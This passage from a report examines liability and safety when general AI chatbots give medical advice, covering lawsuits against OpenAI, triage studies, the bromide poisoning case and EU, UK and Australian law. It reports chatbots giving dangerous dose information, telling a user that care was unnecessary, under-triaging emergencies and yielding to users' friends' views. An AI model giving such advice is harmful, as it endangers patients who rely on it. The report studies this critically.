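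The mother of Sam Nelson, a student at the University of California, Merced, had already sued OpenAI in May 2026. Nelson died of an overdose after ChatGPT gave him information about doses and drug interactions, and his family also allege unlicensed practice. OpenAI called his death heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on "an earlier version of ChatGPT that is no longer available", according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. Withdrawing that version protects later users, but a court would judge the version Nelson used. The Nelson suit also casts doubt on some reports that Winters's was the first over a general chatbot's medical advice.

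No court appears to have decided whether OpenAI is liable for medical advice in any of these cases.

### Disclaimers and terms of service

A company can use its terms to ask a user to give up her right to sue, or to limit what she can recover. Such clauses work poorly against claims for physical injury. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital had made a patient sign before it would admit him, because people who need an essential service have little choice about the terms. A chatbot company could argue that *Tunkl* does not apply because a chatbot is not a hospital and its users can go elsewhere. But courts generally do not let makers use contracts to avoid strict liability for injuries to consumers. A clause that sends disputes to private arbitration could be a bigger obstacle, because it might keep her case from a jury without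 formally limiting her legal rights.

The company can also cite its disclaimer as a warning and argue that the woman knew the assistant made mistakes, so relying on it was unreasonable. This argument is strong if the warning appeared beside the reply and named the danger, for example by saying that stopping a blood thinner can cause a stroke. It is much weaker if the warning was a general sentence in the terms of service. Winters's lawyers say the warnings in his chats faded over time. *Florida Pastor Sues ChatGPT for Practicing Medicine Without a License* reports the complaint's claim that, after one early conversation, ChatGPT never told him to see a doctor. The chat logs should show whether that is true.

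Even a good warning does not excuse a danger that the maker could reasonably have removed through better design. A saw manufacturer cannot leave off a cheap blade guard and rely on a warning to keep fingers clear. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT is not a doctor is a good defense against a malpractice claim, but a much weaker one against a claim that the company left out an affordable safeguard.

### Section 230

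Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law, protects online services from liability as the publisher of information that someone else provided, so a patient generally cannot sue a social network over a stranger's post about blood thinners. The protection does not cover information that the service helped create or develop.

An AI company could argue that its model only rearranges the text it learned from, which other people wrote. That is hard to accept for the reply the woman received. The hospital supplied her chart, but no third party wrote that she should stop her drug three days before the extraction. Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested at a Supreme Court hearing in 2023 that generated content would fall outside the law's protection, and the law's two main authors in Congress have said the same. The company would have a better case if the assistant had only quoted a web page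 accurately.

ArentFox Schiff writes that the judge in Garcia's case rejected a Section 230 defence, but this seems to be a mistake, since the companies based their motion on the First Amendment. Peart, Hafner and Rocher (2026) note in *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* that by October 2025 no court had ruled on whether Section 230 covers AI-generated content.

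### Free speech

The First Amendment limits both licensing laws and suits for damages, because an award of damages can discourage speech as effectively as a ban. That concern influenced the mushroom case. If courts decide that a model's output is protected speech, a company could argue that liability for wrong medical answers would push it to withhold correct ones.

But courts have long awarded damages for harmful professional speech, including a doctor's bad advice, without treating every such case as censorship. A claim that the chatbot lacked a safeguard for one class of drugs would also burden speech far less than a rule making the company liable for every error.

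### The user's own choices

OpenAI can argue that Winters chose to stay in his recliner even though his family urged him to seek care. In most states, a choice like that reduces the damages but doesn't end the case. Under California's rule, if a jury put the woman's losses at $1 million and found her 40% to blame for ignoring the warning, she would receive $600,000. If she were 90% to blame, she would still receive $100,000.

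Winters lives in Florida, where since 2023 people who are more than half to blame for their own injuries cannot recover damages for negligence. If the California court applied Florida law, a jury finding that he was more than half to blame could leave him with nothing. Florida exempts medical malpractice claims from this rule, but the exemption probably wouldn't cover Winters because OpenAI is not a health-care provider.

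The user's choices are a weaker defence when the product encouraged them. Winters alleges that ChatGPT told him medical attention was unnecessary and possibly dangerous, so his failure to get help is part of the harm he alleges. The woman in version A could again say that she asked because she could not judge the answer herself.

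## How safe the advice is when nobody checks it

The people suing OpenAI describe conversations that ended badly, but lawsuits cannot show how often that happens. Researchers have mostly studied this by testing chatbots on written cases. A few have watched members of the public use the chatbots, and one team has read real conversations that users donated.

### The Oxford trial

For *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 British adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten cases, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right response to each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the conditions each case might involve.

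The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of three models (OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+) or to a control group. The control group could use whatever they normally would, usually a search engine or the website of Britain's National Health Service. Participants read a case as if they were the patient, then chose a level of care and named the conditions they suspected.

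Given the full text of a case, the models named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right level of care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time. The control group chose the right level of care about as often as the chatbot users, and its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

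| Who named a relevant condition | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, given the whole case | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| The model, while talking to a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| The participant, afterwards | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

The first drop happened partly because people left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely, and in 16 the opening message gave only part of the necessary information, though in seven of those the participant supplied more later. The models also misinterpreted some messages. Two people described the same brain bleed in very similar words, and one got advice to seek emergency care while the other got advice to lie down in a dark room.

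The second drop happened because people could not tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. The models suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and only 34% were right. The participants' final lists were barely more accurate, at 38.7%.

The participants were not ill, and the researchers paid them £2.25 each to imagine that they were. Someone with a real headache might describe it better, or might be too frightened to think clearly. In these ten cases, with models from 2024, a chatbot was about as useful as a search engine for deciding what to do, and the trial doesn't show that the chatbots made people choose worse care.

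Bean and colleagues then replaced the participants with a model that played the patient. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real people did. Their scores also did not predict which cases real people would get wrong. Many later safety tests rely on simulated or scripted patients, so their results may be too optimistic.

In version A, the assistant can find out from the connected hospital record why the woman takes her blood thinner, even if she forgets to mention it. But the record probably does not show how much work her dentist has planned, and she may not know that this matters.

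### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

The most widely quoted figure on consumer health AI comes from *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026). Triage means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. In *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026), Mount Sinai, whose medical school did the study, calls it the first independent safety evaluation of ChatGPT Health.

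Researchers tested ChatGPT Health on 60 short cases written by doctors, each in 16 versions that varied details such as the patient's race, sex and difficulty getting to a doctor. Each time, it had to pick one of four answers: monitor at home, see a doctor within weeks, see one within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department. It chose less urgent care than the patient needed (under-triage) in 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%). It also recommended seeing a doctor in 64.8% of responses to cases that patients could have managed at home, though it never sent those patients to the emergency department.

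The 51.6% is based on only 64 responses to four cases, which covered two illnesses, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood). Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 failures. Sixteen versions of one case are much weaker evidence about a product than sixteen different patients would be. When the researchers tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and meningitis, none of ChatGPT Health's 128 responses under-triaged the patient.

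ChatGPT Health's explanations for the asthma failures are still worrying. They mentioned that carbon dioxide was building up in the patient's blood, an early sign of failing breathing, but discounted it, partly because he could still speak in full sentences.

In borderline cases, the advice changed in 13.3% of responses when the description mentioned that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor, compared with 3.3% when it didn't. Nearly all the changed answers stayed within the range doctors considered acceptable. The results were worse in the case of a man who had thought about taking a lot of pills. A banner offering crisis help appeared in all 16 responses, but in none after the researchers added normal blood test results.

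An OpenAI spokesperson told Digital Health Insights that the company welcomed the research but had built ChatGPT Health for conversations in which users add details when asked follow-up questions. The researchers replied that their cases gave the tool clearer information than most users would. According to OPB's *ChatGPT might give you bad medical advice, studies warn* (2026), OpenAI also said that the Oxford trial had used an older version of ChatGPT and that the company had since corrected some of the problems.

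Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested part of OpenAI's objection in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*. ChatGPT Health was unavailable in their region, so they ran the 60 published cases through six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. On the four emergency cases, under-triage was 17% in the original exam format. It rose to 50% when they rewrote the cases as a patient might and let the models answer in prose. When the models received the same rewritten messages but had to answer with one letter, it was 21%.

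Every under-triaged prose answer was graded as "within 24 to 48 hours", the second most urgent option. But for ketoacidosis without lab results, the models typically told the patient to check glucose and ketones immediately, get seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or the patient couldn't take them. A doctor who reviewed a sample of 23 prose answers rated 20 as safe, and did not agree that the asthma case had to go to the emergency department. This is only one doctor's opinion on a small sample, but much of the reported failure rate seems to depend on how researchers grade prose advice.

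Across all the cases, 60% of the prose answers made the urgency depend on something the patient had to check or report. This supports OpenAI's point that a single reply is only the start of a consultation. But longer conversations have their own problems. Peart and colleagues tested six models on everyday conversations in which a user also mentioned five signs of depression, psychosis or domestic abuse. When all five came in one message, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.3, DeepSeek V4 and Llama 4 Maverick responded as experienced support workers thought they should in 26% to 59% of conversations. When the signs were spread over 21 messages, the figure was 3% to 6%. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 did much better, with 68% to 97% and 59% to 87%. Patients can also mention asthma symptoms in passing, although these are not the same as signs of distress.

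### What the newest models change

Several of these results are already dated. GPT-4o, the best-known model in the Oxford trial, scored far below GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 in *KlinikeBench* (2026), a September test of clinical ability that covers more than diagnosis. The finding that models working alone choose the right level of care only slightly more than half the time is almost certainly out of date.

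*TeleMedBench* (November 2026) tests models, including the recent Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon, in simulated online consultations. The models met the requirements for triage and referral more consistently than those for medication and follow-up. The woman's question is about medication, so the improvement in recognising emergencies may help her less than it helps someone with chest pain.

Neither benchmark overturns the Oxford trial's main finding, that there is a gap between the medical knowledge in a model and what a person gets out of it. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls this the "preformulation gap". Most tests give the model a case that a clinician has already organised, but the hard part of a consultation is getting the story out of the patient. Nobody appears to have repeated the Oxford trial with models from the second half of 2026.

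Better models could narrow the gap by asking more questions. In *TeleMedBench*, doing so helped models learn the relevant history. *CARE-Bench* (2026), a test of triage advice for patients, suggests that when someone describes a symptom vaguely, the best reply may be a question and a brief safety warning, because a long answer that mixes home remedies with emergency advice leaves the reader unsure what to do.

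Even doctors can overlook good advice from an AI model. In *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025, since updated), 101 American doctors worked through written cases with and without AI help. They did better with GPT-5.4 than with conventional resources, but they often left out useful suggestions it had made, and they still scored below many AI systems working alone. Better models alone therefore probably won't stop patients from missing good advice.

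### What real conversations contain

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How Safe Is ChatGPT Health Advice?*, studied real conversations instead of inventing patients. They paid 1,252 ChatGPT users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan to donate their complete chat histories and found 15,555 conversations about health. They then used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to score the replies for safety on a seven-point scale.

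Most conversations scored well, but between 20.6% and 26.3%, depending on the country, contained at least one high-risk reply. For questions about symptoms or existing illnesses, the share was between a third and a half. One of the researchers read 128 of the high-risk conversations and found a specific fault in every one. In 56 of them, ChatGPT failed to send the user to a professional or played down the urgency. In one conversation, it advised a parent against tuberculosis screening for an infant who had been exposed to the disease.

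Risk also depended on who was asking. For 5,657 conversations, Gemini scored the replies again with a summary of what the user had revealed in earlier chats, and the share rated high-risk rose by 13 to 17 percentage points. Ratings of fitness advice got much worse, because fasting or lifting heavy weights is usually harmless but can be dangerous for someone with an ulcer or recent surgery. In the high-risk cases the researchers examined, the necessary information was usually in the user's history, but ChatGPT used it to adjust its tone without becoming more careful. Connecting a patient's medical records to a chatbot therefore does not guarantee that the records will change its advice.

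The share of conversations scored as high-risk rose with each newer main model from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1 in all four countries, although GPT-5.2 did better in two of them. The scoring method may explain some of the rise. Each conversation received the score of its worst reply, so a model that keeps people talking for longer has more chances to fail. The donors were also paid online workers, not a cross-section of patients, and no clinician scored the full set. Most importantly, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could not see what happened to people after ChatGPT advised them.

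### Where caution sends people

Chatbots often refer people to doctors, but their advice can still be unsafe. *Patient-initiated conversational AI between appointments in breast cancer care* (Sidiropoulou, da Ponte and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which 97% of 908 replies advised consulting a professional. It also cites a test in which doctors judged between 5% and 13% of 888 replies unsafe, depending on the model. For example, a reply may recommend a doctor in its last line after giving the reader reasons not to see one.

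Cautious advice can itself change the care patients receive. In an experiment by Chen and colleagues at a Chinese hospital, patients offered a chatbot got fewer prescriptions and more tests. All the patients had already booked appointments, so the experiment cannot show whether a chatbot makes people seek care. Those offered the chatbot were less satisfied and less willing to follow their doctor's advice. Doctors found them less compliant too, but said they described their symptoms more clearly. The drop in prescriptions faded over the following months, while the increase in testing persisted at 1.6 percentage points.

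Total spending did not change, and there was no sign of worse health in the short term. Patients offered the chatbot were 1.2 percentage points less likely to return to the hospital within two weeks, but that result was only marginally significant and could mean they sought care elsewhere. Chen and colleagues do not say whether patients were better off overall. Chinese doctors often overprescribe antibiotics, so fewer prescriptions may be an improvement, but some patients may have missed drugs they needed.

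A general caution about medicines could harm the woman taking the blood thinner. A chatbot that dwells on the risk of bleeding may persuade her to stop a drug that protects her from a stroke. Safe advice would tell her specifically to keep taking it until she has spoken to whoever prescribed it.

### A man who replaced salt with bromide

A 60-year-old man who wanted to cut chloride out of his diet replaced table salt (sodium chloride) with sodium bromide he had bought online. He did this for three months after consulting ChatGPT, according to the case report quoted in 404 Media's *Guy Gives Himself 19th Century Psychiatric Illness After Consulting With ChatGPT*. He arrived at an emergency department believing that his neighbour was poisoning him, and he was hallucinating. He had bromism, or bromide poisoning, which has been rare for decades. *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet*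 (Illingworth, 2026) gives his bromide level as 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3, and says he spent three weeks in hospital.

In August 2025, doctors published the case of a patient who developed bromism after seeking diet advice from ChatGPT. OpenAI pointed to the disclaimer in its terms of service when asked about the case, according to Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'*.

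A case report like this can show that an injury is possible and describe how it happened. The blood test leaves little doubt about the poisoning. ChatGPT's part is less certain, because the doctors never saw the conversation. They asked an older model a similar question, and its answer included bromide. But the man might have asked about replacing chloride without mentioning food, and bromide can replace chloride in some cleaning products. One case also cannot show how many other people asked the same question and ignored the answer.

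In October 2026 Illingworth put the man's question to four current chatbots. None repeated the mistake, though he thought their answers left out important things. This was one person's informal test, but it suggests that companies can correct an error once it becomes famous. Unpublished errors are harder for them to find.

### Who is better off

Some people have no doctor to ask. According to Digital Health Insights, OpenAI says about 70% of health conversations on ChatGPT take place outside clinic hours, and more than 580,000 messages a week come from places more than half an hour from a hospital. Peart and colleagues cite a survey in which 19% of Americans who had used AI for information about physical or mental health said a major reason was that they could not afford a provider.

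In a British survey of people who used chatbots for their mental health, two-thirds found them beneficial, and 20% said a chatbot had helped them avoid a possible crisis. But 11% said they had received harmful information about suicide. These are users' own impressions, and the survey may have missed people whom a chatbot harmed badly.

Little evidence shows that chatbots get people to care sooner. The systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* includes one study that found a shorter wait for appropriate care during a COVID-19 surge. The tools in the review are older and more limited than general assistants. Their under-triage rates ranged from 2% to 17.2%, and no study reported a serious injury caused by the triage.

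In the study by Wu and colleagues, GPT-5.4 often suggested appropriate steps that the doctors had omitted, so a patient could plausibly use it to spot a gap in her care. Stories of patients who found the right diagnosis with a chatbot after doctors had missed it are also common, and there is no reason to doubt all of them. But patients who chased a wrong diagnosis have less reason to tell their story, so nobody can estimate a success rate from these stories.

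### No count of injuries

Drug manufacturers in the United States must report serious injuries from their products to the FDA, and patients and doctors can report them too. Medical device makers have a similar duty. No equivalent system covers general assistants, whose makers do not treat them as devices. Chua, McMahon and Kos (2026) conclude in *Shadow AI in Consumer Health* that the scale of the problem is unknown.

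Doctors are badly placed to fill the gap. Sidiropoulou and colleagues note that a patient's conversation with a chatbot is usually missing from her medical record, so the hospital sees only its consequences. If the woman has a stroke, her chart may record that she stopped her blood thinner but not why. The AI company has the conversation but usually never learns of the stroke. The AI Incident Database, a public website, accepts reports from anyone, and its 2025 entry *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* covers the bromide poisoning. Voluntary reports cannot show how often such harm occurs, because nobody knows how many cases go unreported.

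Without a known rate of harm, a calculation can only show how large the harm could be. Suppose that 1 in 10 of the 300 million people who ask ChatGPT about health each week, or 30 million, asks a question where a wrong answer could cause an injury. Suppose also that 1% of those people, or 300,000, get a dangerous answer, and that 1 in 10 of them, or 30,000, acts on it. If 1 in 10 of those who act is injured, there would be 3,000 injuries a week, or about 156,000 a year.

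Only the 300 million figure comes from data. If two of the other figures were each off by a factor of three, the total would be about 330 a week if both were too high and 27,000 if both were too low.

Even an exact count of injuries would not show whether the assistant does more harm than good. Without it, the same 30 million people would have searched the web, asked a friend, called a doctor or done nothing, and some of them would have been injured. If 3,000 are injured each week with the assistant and 4,000 would have been without it, the assistant prevents 1,000 injuries a week. If only 2,000 would have been injured without it, the assistant adds 1,000.

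Two studies offer partial comparisons. In the Oxford trial, people with a chatbot chose the right care about as often as people without one. Wu and colleagues found that following AI recommendations risked severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% for doing nothing. But those cases were questions that doctors had sent to specialists, and most patients with a serious problem would take some action. Over 80% of the models' severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test, which a patient would be unlikely to notice.

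Measuring how safe unchecked advice is would require following people over time. In *Symptom checkers*, Donner-Banzhoff, Schaefer and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers need to recruit many more people than past studies did, enrol them at home in advance, and record their symptoms and the care they go on to use. Companies that connect hospital records could do some of this more cheaply. With users' consent, OpenAI could check whether people whom ChatGPT told to wait later went to an emergency department, and compare them with similar patients who never asked. It would need to make a new privacy promise, because this would use the records for more than answering users' questions.

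## How Europe, the United Kingdom and Australia draw the line

Outside the United States, the privacy gap is much narrower, but the gap in device law is about the same. The rules on injury claims are changing in the EU, where countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a law that treats software as a product.

OpenAI confirmed in January that it would not release its health feature in Europe until it had worked through additional compliance measures, according to *ChatGPT Health likely to be regulated as 'medical device' in the UK* (Pye, 2026). Europeans can still paste test results into ordinary ChatGPT or upload a photo of a prescription. In Europe, then, version A means the woman gives her records to a general assistant herself.

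### Health data keeps its protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects health data regardless of who holds it. Companies may not process this data unless an exception applies, and for a consumer assistant the obvious exception is the user's explicit consent. The regulation also applies to American companies that offer services to people in the EU.

The definition covers anything that reveals a person's state of health. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice held that it includes what customers enter when they order pharmacy-only medicines online. A question about stopping a blood thinner, asked from an account in the woman's name, almost certainly counts too.

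The American problem of records losing their legal protection when they leave the hospital therefore hardly arises. The GDPR applies in version A, in version B (where the hospital supplies the assistant) and in version C (where a fictional character claims to be a doctor). The woman can ask for a copy of her data or have it deleted, and she can claim compensation for a violation, including for distress. The company generally has 72 hours to report a breach to the data protection authority, which can impose fines of up to 4% of worldwide annual turnover.

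The weak point is consent. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik (2026) point out in *Emerging shadow health systems* that a hospital is bound by medical confidentiality whatever its patients agree to, while an AI company relies mainly on contract terms and on consent from people who cannot realistically judge what they are agreeing to. They want companies to ask for separate consent before training models on health data, without offering discounts or extra services in exchange. The GDPR already requires consent to be specific and freely given, so this would mostly spell out existing law. Their call for stricter limits on profiling and advertising would go further. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries this summer, though it has said they do not influence the answers.

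### Who may give medical advice

Licensing laws differ from country to country. France makes it an offence for someone without a medical qualification to take part habitually in diagnosing or treating illness. Germany requires anyone who treats illness professionally without being a doctor to hold a permit. These laws resemble the American medical practice acts, and it is just as unclear whether software can break them.

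The United Kingdom and Australia mainly protect titles. In Britain almost anyone may give medical advice, but it is an offence to pretend "wilfully and falsely" to be a registered doctor. Emilie, the Character.AI psychiatrist in the Pennsylvania case, claimed to be registered in the United Kingdom. A British prosecutor would have to show that the company wilfully made this false claim, which is hard when a model made it up during a chat. The reply in version A breaks no such rule because it claims no title.

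### The EU's definition of a medical device

The EU's Medical Device Regulation covers software that its manufacturer intends for a medical purpose, such as diagnosis or treatment. It excludes general-purpose and wellbeing software. The software's label, instructions, advertising and clinical evaluation establish what the manufacturer intends.

This test is narrower than the American one because a company's knowledge of how people use its product matters much less unless its advertising mentions that use.

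In *Brain Products* (2012), the Court of Justice held that a system for recording brain activity was not a medical device if its maker did not intend it for medical use. In *Snitem* (2017), it held that a software function that checked prescriptions against a patient's data for drug interactions and excessive doses was a medical device, although the software never touched the patient's body.

The assistant in version A reads a patient's data and advises on her drug, which is close to what the software in *Snitem* did, but only that software had a declared medical purpose. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik conclude that a company can stay outside the regulation through its disclaimers and product descriptions. That is broadly right, although a disclaimer would not cancel the effect of an advertisement that promised help with treatment decisions.

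If a company made such a promise, its software would be at least class IIa because it would inform treatment decisions, and class III, the highest class, if a wrong decision could cause death or irreversible harm. Stopping a blood thinner can cause both, so an independent body would have to review the clinical evidence before the assistant went on sale. In version B, the declared purpose is easier to find, and a hospital that puts its own name on the model may take on some of the manufacturer's duties.

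Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik propose reversing the presumption, so that software processing clinical-grade health data and giving personal health guidance would count as medical unless its maker showed otherwise. Alternatively, the European Commission could add such assistants to an annex of the regulation that covers products with no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses and dermal fillers. Both proposals fit an assistant connected to users' health records well, but an ordinary chat less well. A company might respond by dropping the connection while its users went on uploading the same documents by hand.

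### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on the makers of "high-risk" systems, who must manage risks, check their data for bias and keep detailed documentation. A system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device that needs independent review, or because its use is on a separate list.

European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties. It dates from 8 July 2026.

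| Applies from | Rules | Effect on a general assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models | The company must document its model, and makers of the most capable models must also assess systemic risks |
| 2 August 2026 | Most other rules, including the duty to disclose that a chatbot is AI | The company must make this clear unless it is obvious, which matters most in version C |
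| 2 December 2027 (previously 2 August 2026) | High-risk duties for listed uses | The list includes emergency patient triage, but only for systems intended for it |
| 2 August 2028 (previously 2 August 2027) | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products | Applies only if the assistant is a medical device |

The delay happened partly because the technical standards were not ready. By October 2026 the standards bodies had published only one, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline (2025, since updated). The law firm Taylor Wessing reports that legislators rejected a proposal to take medical devices out of the act's direct high-risk regime, so device makers will have to follow both the act and medical device law.

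For a general assistant, the dates matter less than whether it is classed as a medical device. If it is not, the high-risk duties attached to that classification do not apply. The rules for general-purpose models do not require any evidence that medical answers are safe. The act's definition of systemic risk mentions public health, but the code of practice for these models concentrates on dangers such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. The act's ban on manipulative systems does not cover a model that merely confuses two drugs.

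### General product safety

The General Product Safety Regulation applies to consumer products that lack a more specific EU safety law. It requires products to be safe under normal or "reasonably foreseeable" use, so a disclaimer cannot by itself establish that a product is safe. Asking an assistant about one's medicines is a foreseeable use, and on this point the regulation fits the woman's case better than device law does.

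It is unclear whether the EU's General Product Safety Regulation applies to health chatbots, because it defines a product as an "item" and does not name stand-alone software. Van Kolfschooten and Petročnik treat health chatbots as covered, but note that no safety standards exist for them, so a regulator would have little to judge a chatbot's replies against. They propose standards based on what an assistant does, with clinical benchmarks it would have to meet.

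The regulation would also help produce the missing count of injuries. A manufacturer that learns its product has caused a death or serious injury must report it to the authorities without undue delay. An AI company could learn this from a lawsuit or a doctor's published case report.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, and its strictest duties apply to those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with duties that include assessing and reducing systemic risks, including harm to users' physical and mental well-being, and submitting to independent audits. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual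 revenue, although designation is not a finding of wrongdoing, as Search Engine Journal notes.

The designation rests on ChatGPT's web search feature, which had about 159.1 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", and it is unclear how much of it beyond search is covered. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) argue in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that ordinary chat could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess. If that argument fails, a reply based on web pages about tooth extractions would be covered, while one based only on the woman's prescription might not be, and a user would seldom notice the difference.

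Even on the wider reading, the act deals with risks across the whole service. OpenAI might have to examine and address how often ChatGPT tells people to stop essential drugs, but the woman would not get a standard for judging the answer she received. The act may help research more, because vetted researchers can request OpenAI's data to study systemic risks, which could show how often dangerous advice occurs. Connecting that advice to injuries would still require hospital records.

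Other companies have not had an assistant designated. The law firm Burges Salmon expects those with live web search to read the decision closely.

### Suing under the new Product Liability Directive

In 2021 the European Union's Court of Justice decided a case similar to the American mushroom case. An Austrian newspaper had recommended treating rheumatic pain with grated horseradish, but told readers to leave it on for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic skin reaction. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the error was in the advice and not in the printed paper.

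The new Product Liability Directive imposes strict liability for defective products. It counts software, including AI systems, as a product, and it covers free services if a company supplies them commercially. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, and a substantial update can count as a new product. An assistant already on sale may therefore come under the directive the next time its model undergoes a major change.

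Several of its rules would help the woman:

- A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and must presume a defect if the company does not comply.
- If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must presume a defect or a causal link that she has shown to be likely.
- Courts must take account of reasonably foreseeable use, so the company's statement that its assistant is not for medical advice would not be decisive.
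- The company cannot use a contract to exclude or limit its liability. Chua and colleagues list terms under which OpenAI and Anthropic cap their liability at $100, or at recent fees if those are higher. Such a cap would not apply to her claim.

Her main difficulty would be that the directive's preamble says information is not a product, and gives the contents of e-books and media files as examples. The company would say that its software worked and that she is complaining about information. She would say that the software's function is to generate answers, so a dangerous answer is a malfunction. Her argument seems stronger, because nobody wrote the answer before she asked and the program produced it from her data. No court has yet decided this question under the new directive.

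If a country misses the deadline, people injured there generally cannot rely on the directive to sue a private company. National law still governs claims based on carelessness, because the Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

### The United Kingdom

The UK kept most of the GDPR when it left the EU, so the woman's data would have similar protection there. The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) regulates medical devices, and its position on general assistants still rests on a short blog post, *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023). According to the post, a model is unlikely to be a device if it has only general purposes and its developer makes no medical claims. It is likely to be one if the developer adapts or directs it towards medical purposes, or claims that people can use it for them.

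ChatGPT had no health feature when the MHRA wrote this. A feature that connects to hospital records and explains them looks much more like a model "directed toward" medical purposes, which may be why Pye's article described ChatGPT Health as likely to be a device in the UK. The law firm Bird & Bird similarly distinguishes a tool that analyses a user's information over time to advise on preventing a condition, which may be a device, from one that filters general information as a search engine does.

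The MHRA took a stricter view of disclaimers in its July 2026 guidance on AI scribes, which write up doctors' consultations. A disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" does not keep a product outside device law if its maker makes or implies medical claims elsewhere, including in online advertisements. The MHRA also ranks warnings as the weakest way to reduce a risk and expects makers to design against foreseeable misuse first. The same reasoning would count against an AI company that advertised help with test results and relied on a disclaimer. It would not apply to a company that makes no medical claims for its assistant, and the duty to design against misuse applies only to device makers.

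These rules may change. A national commission on AI in health care reported in September, and the government accepted its recommendations in October, according to the MHRA's *What the National Commission’s recommendations mean for you* (2026). The commission mainly concluded that regulation should be more proportionate and cover a product's whole life and the health system around it. Accepting the recommendations did not change the definition of a device.

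The Online Safety Act gives the woman little protection. It mainly regulates search services and services where users share content with each other, and Peart and colleagues note that general assistants have so far fallen outside its narrow definitions. The act more easily covers a site like the one in version C, because its users publish characters for others to talk to. Extending the act to general assistants would give their providers duties to reduce content that promotes suicide or serious self-harm. But for adults, the act mostly concerns illegal content, and mistaken advice about a blood thinner is not illegal.

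If she were injured, the law on defective products would help her less than it would in the EU. The Consumer Protection Act 1987 defines a product as goods or electricity, and barristers at Outer Temple Chambers describe "intense controversy" over whether ChatGPT Health fits that definition. They suggest a negligence claim as the alternative. She would have to prove that the company owed her a duty of care, as in the United States, but the company could not rely on its liability cap, because British consumer law does not let a business limit its liability for negligently causing death or injury.

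### Australia

Australia's device regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), also relies on the manufacturer's intended purpose. Under the Therapeutic Goods Act, that purpose comes from the label, instructions, advertising and technical documents, much as in the EU. Device law therefore covers an assistant that its maker promotes for diagnosis or treatment, but not a general assistant with no medical claims. Chua and colleagues observe that the TGA, the MHRA and the FDA all rely on intended use, and that companies use their terms of service to avoid regulation.

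Since 2021 Australia has also excluded some health software for consumers, such as tools that help people manage a condition that is not serious. An assistant that recommends stopping a blood thinner would not qualify, but it does not need the exclusion if its maker has declared no medical purpose.

Australian privacy law treats health information as sensitive and generally requires consent to collect it. It covers businesses with a turnover above A$3 million, so a large AI company must comply even though it is not a health-care provider.

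Australia reached part of the EU's new position first. Its consumer law counts computer software as goods and makes manufacturers liable for injuries caused by goods with a safety defect. In 2016 a federal court applied that definition to computer games that customers had downloaded from the American company Valve. An assistant runs mostly on its maker's computers, so the maker could argue that it supplies a service and that the only goods are the app on the woman's phone.

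## What standard of care should apply

Australia treats software as a product, and the EU soon will, but this doesn't settle how good an assistant's medical answers have to be. Whether the reply to the woman taking the blood thinner was careless depends on what a court compares it with, such as a doctor's advice, a reference book or another company's assistant. Scholars, doctors' groups and legislators have made at least eight proposals. Some set a level of care, and others change who pays for mistakes or who runs the assistant.

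### How the comparison settles the duties

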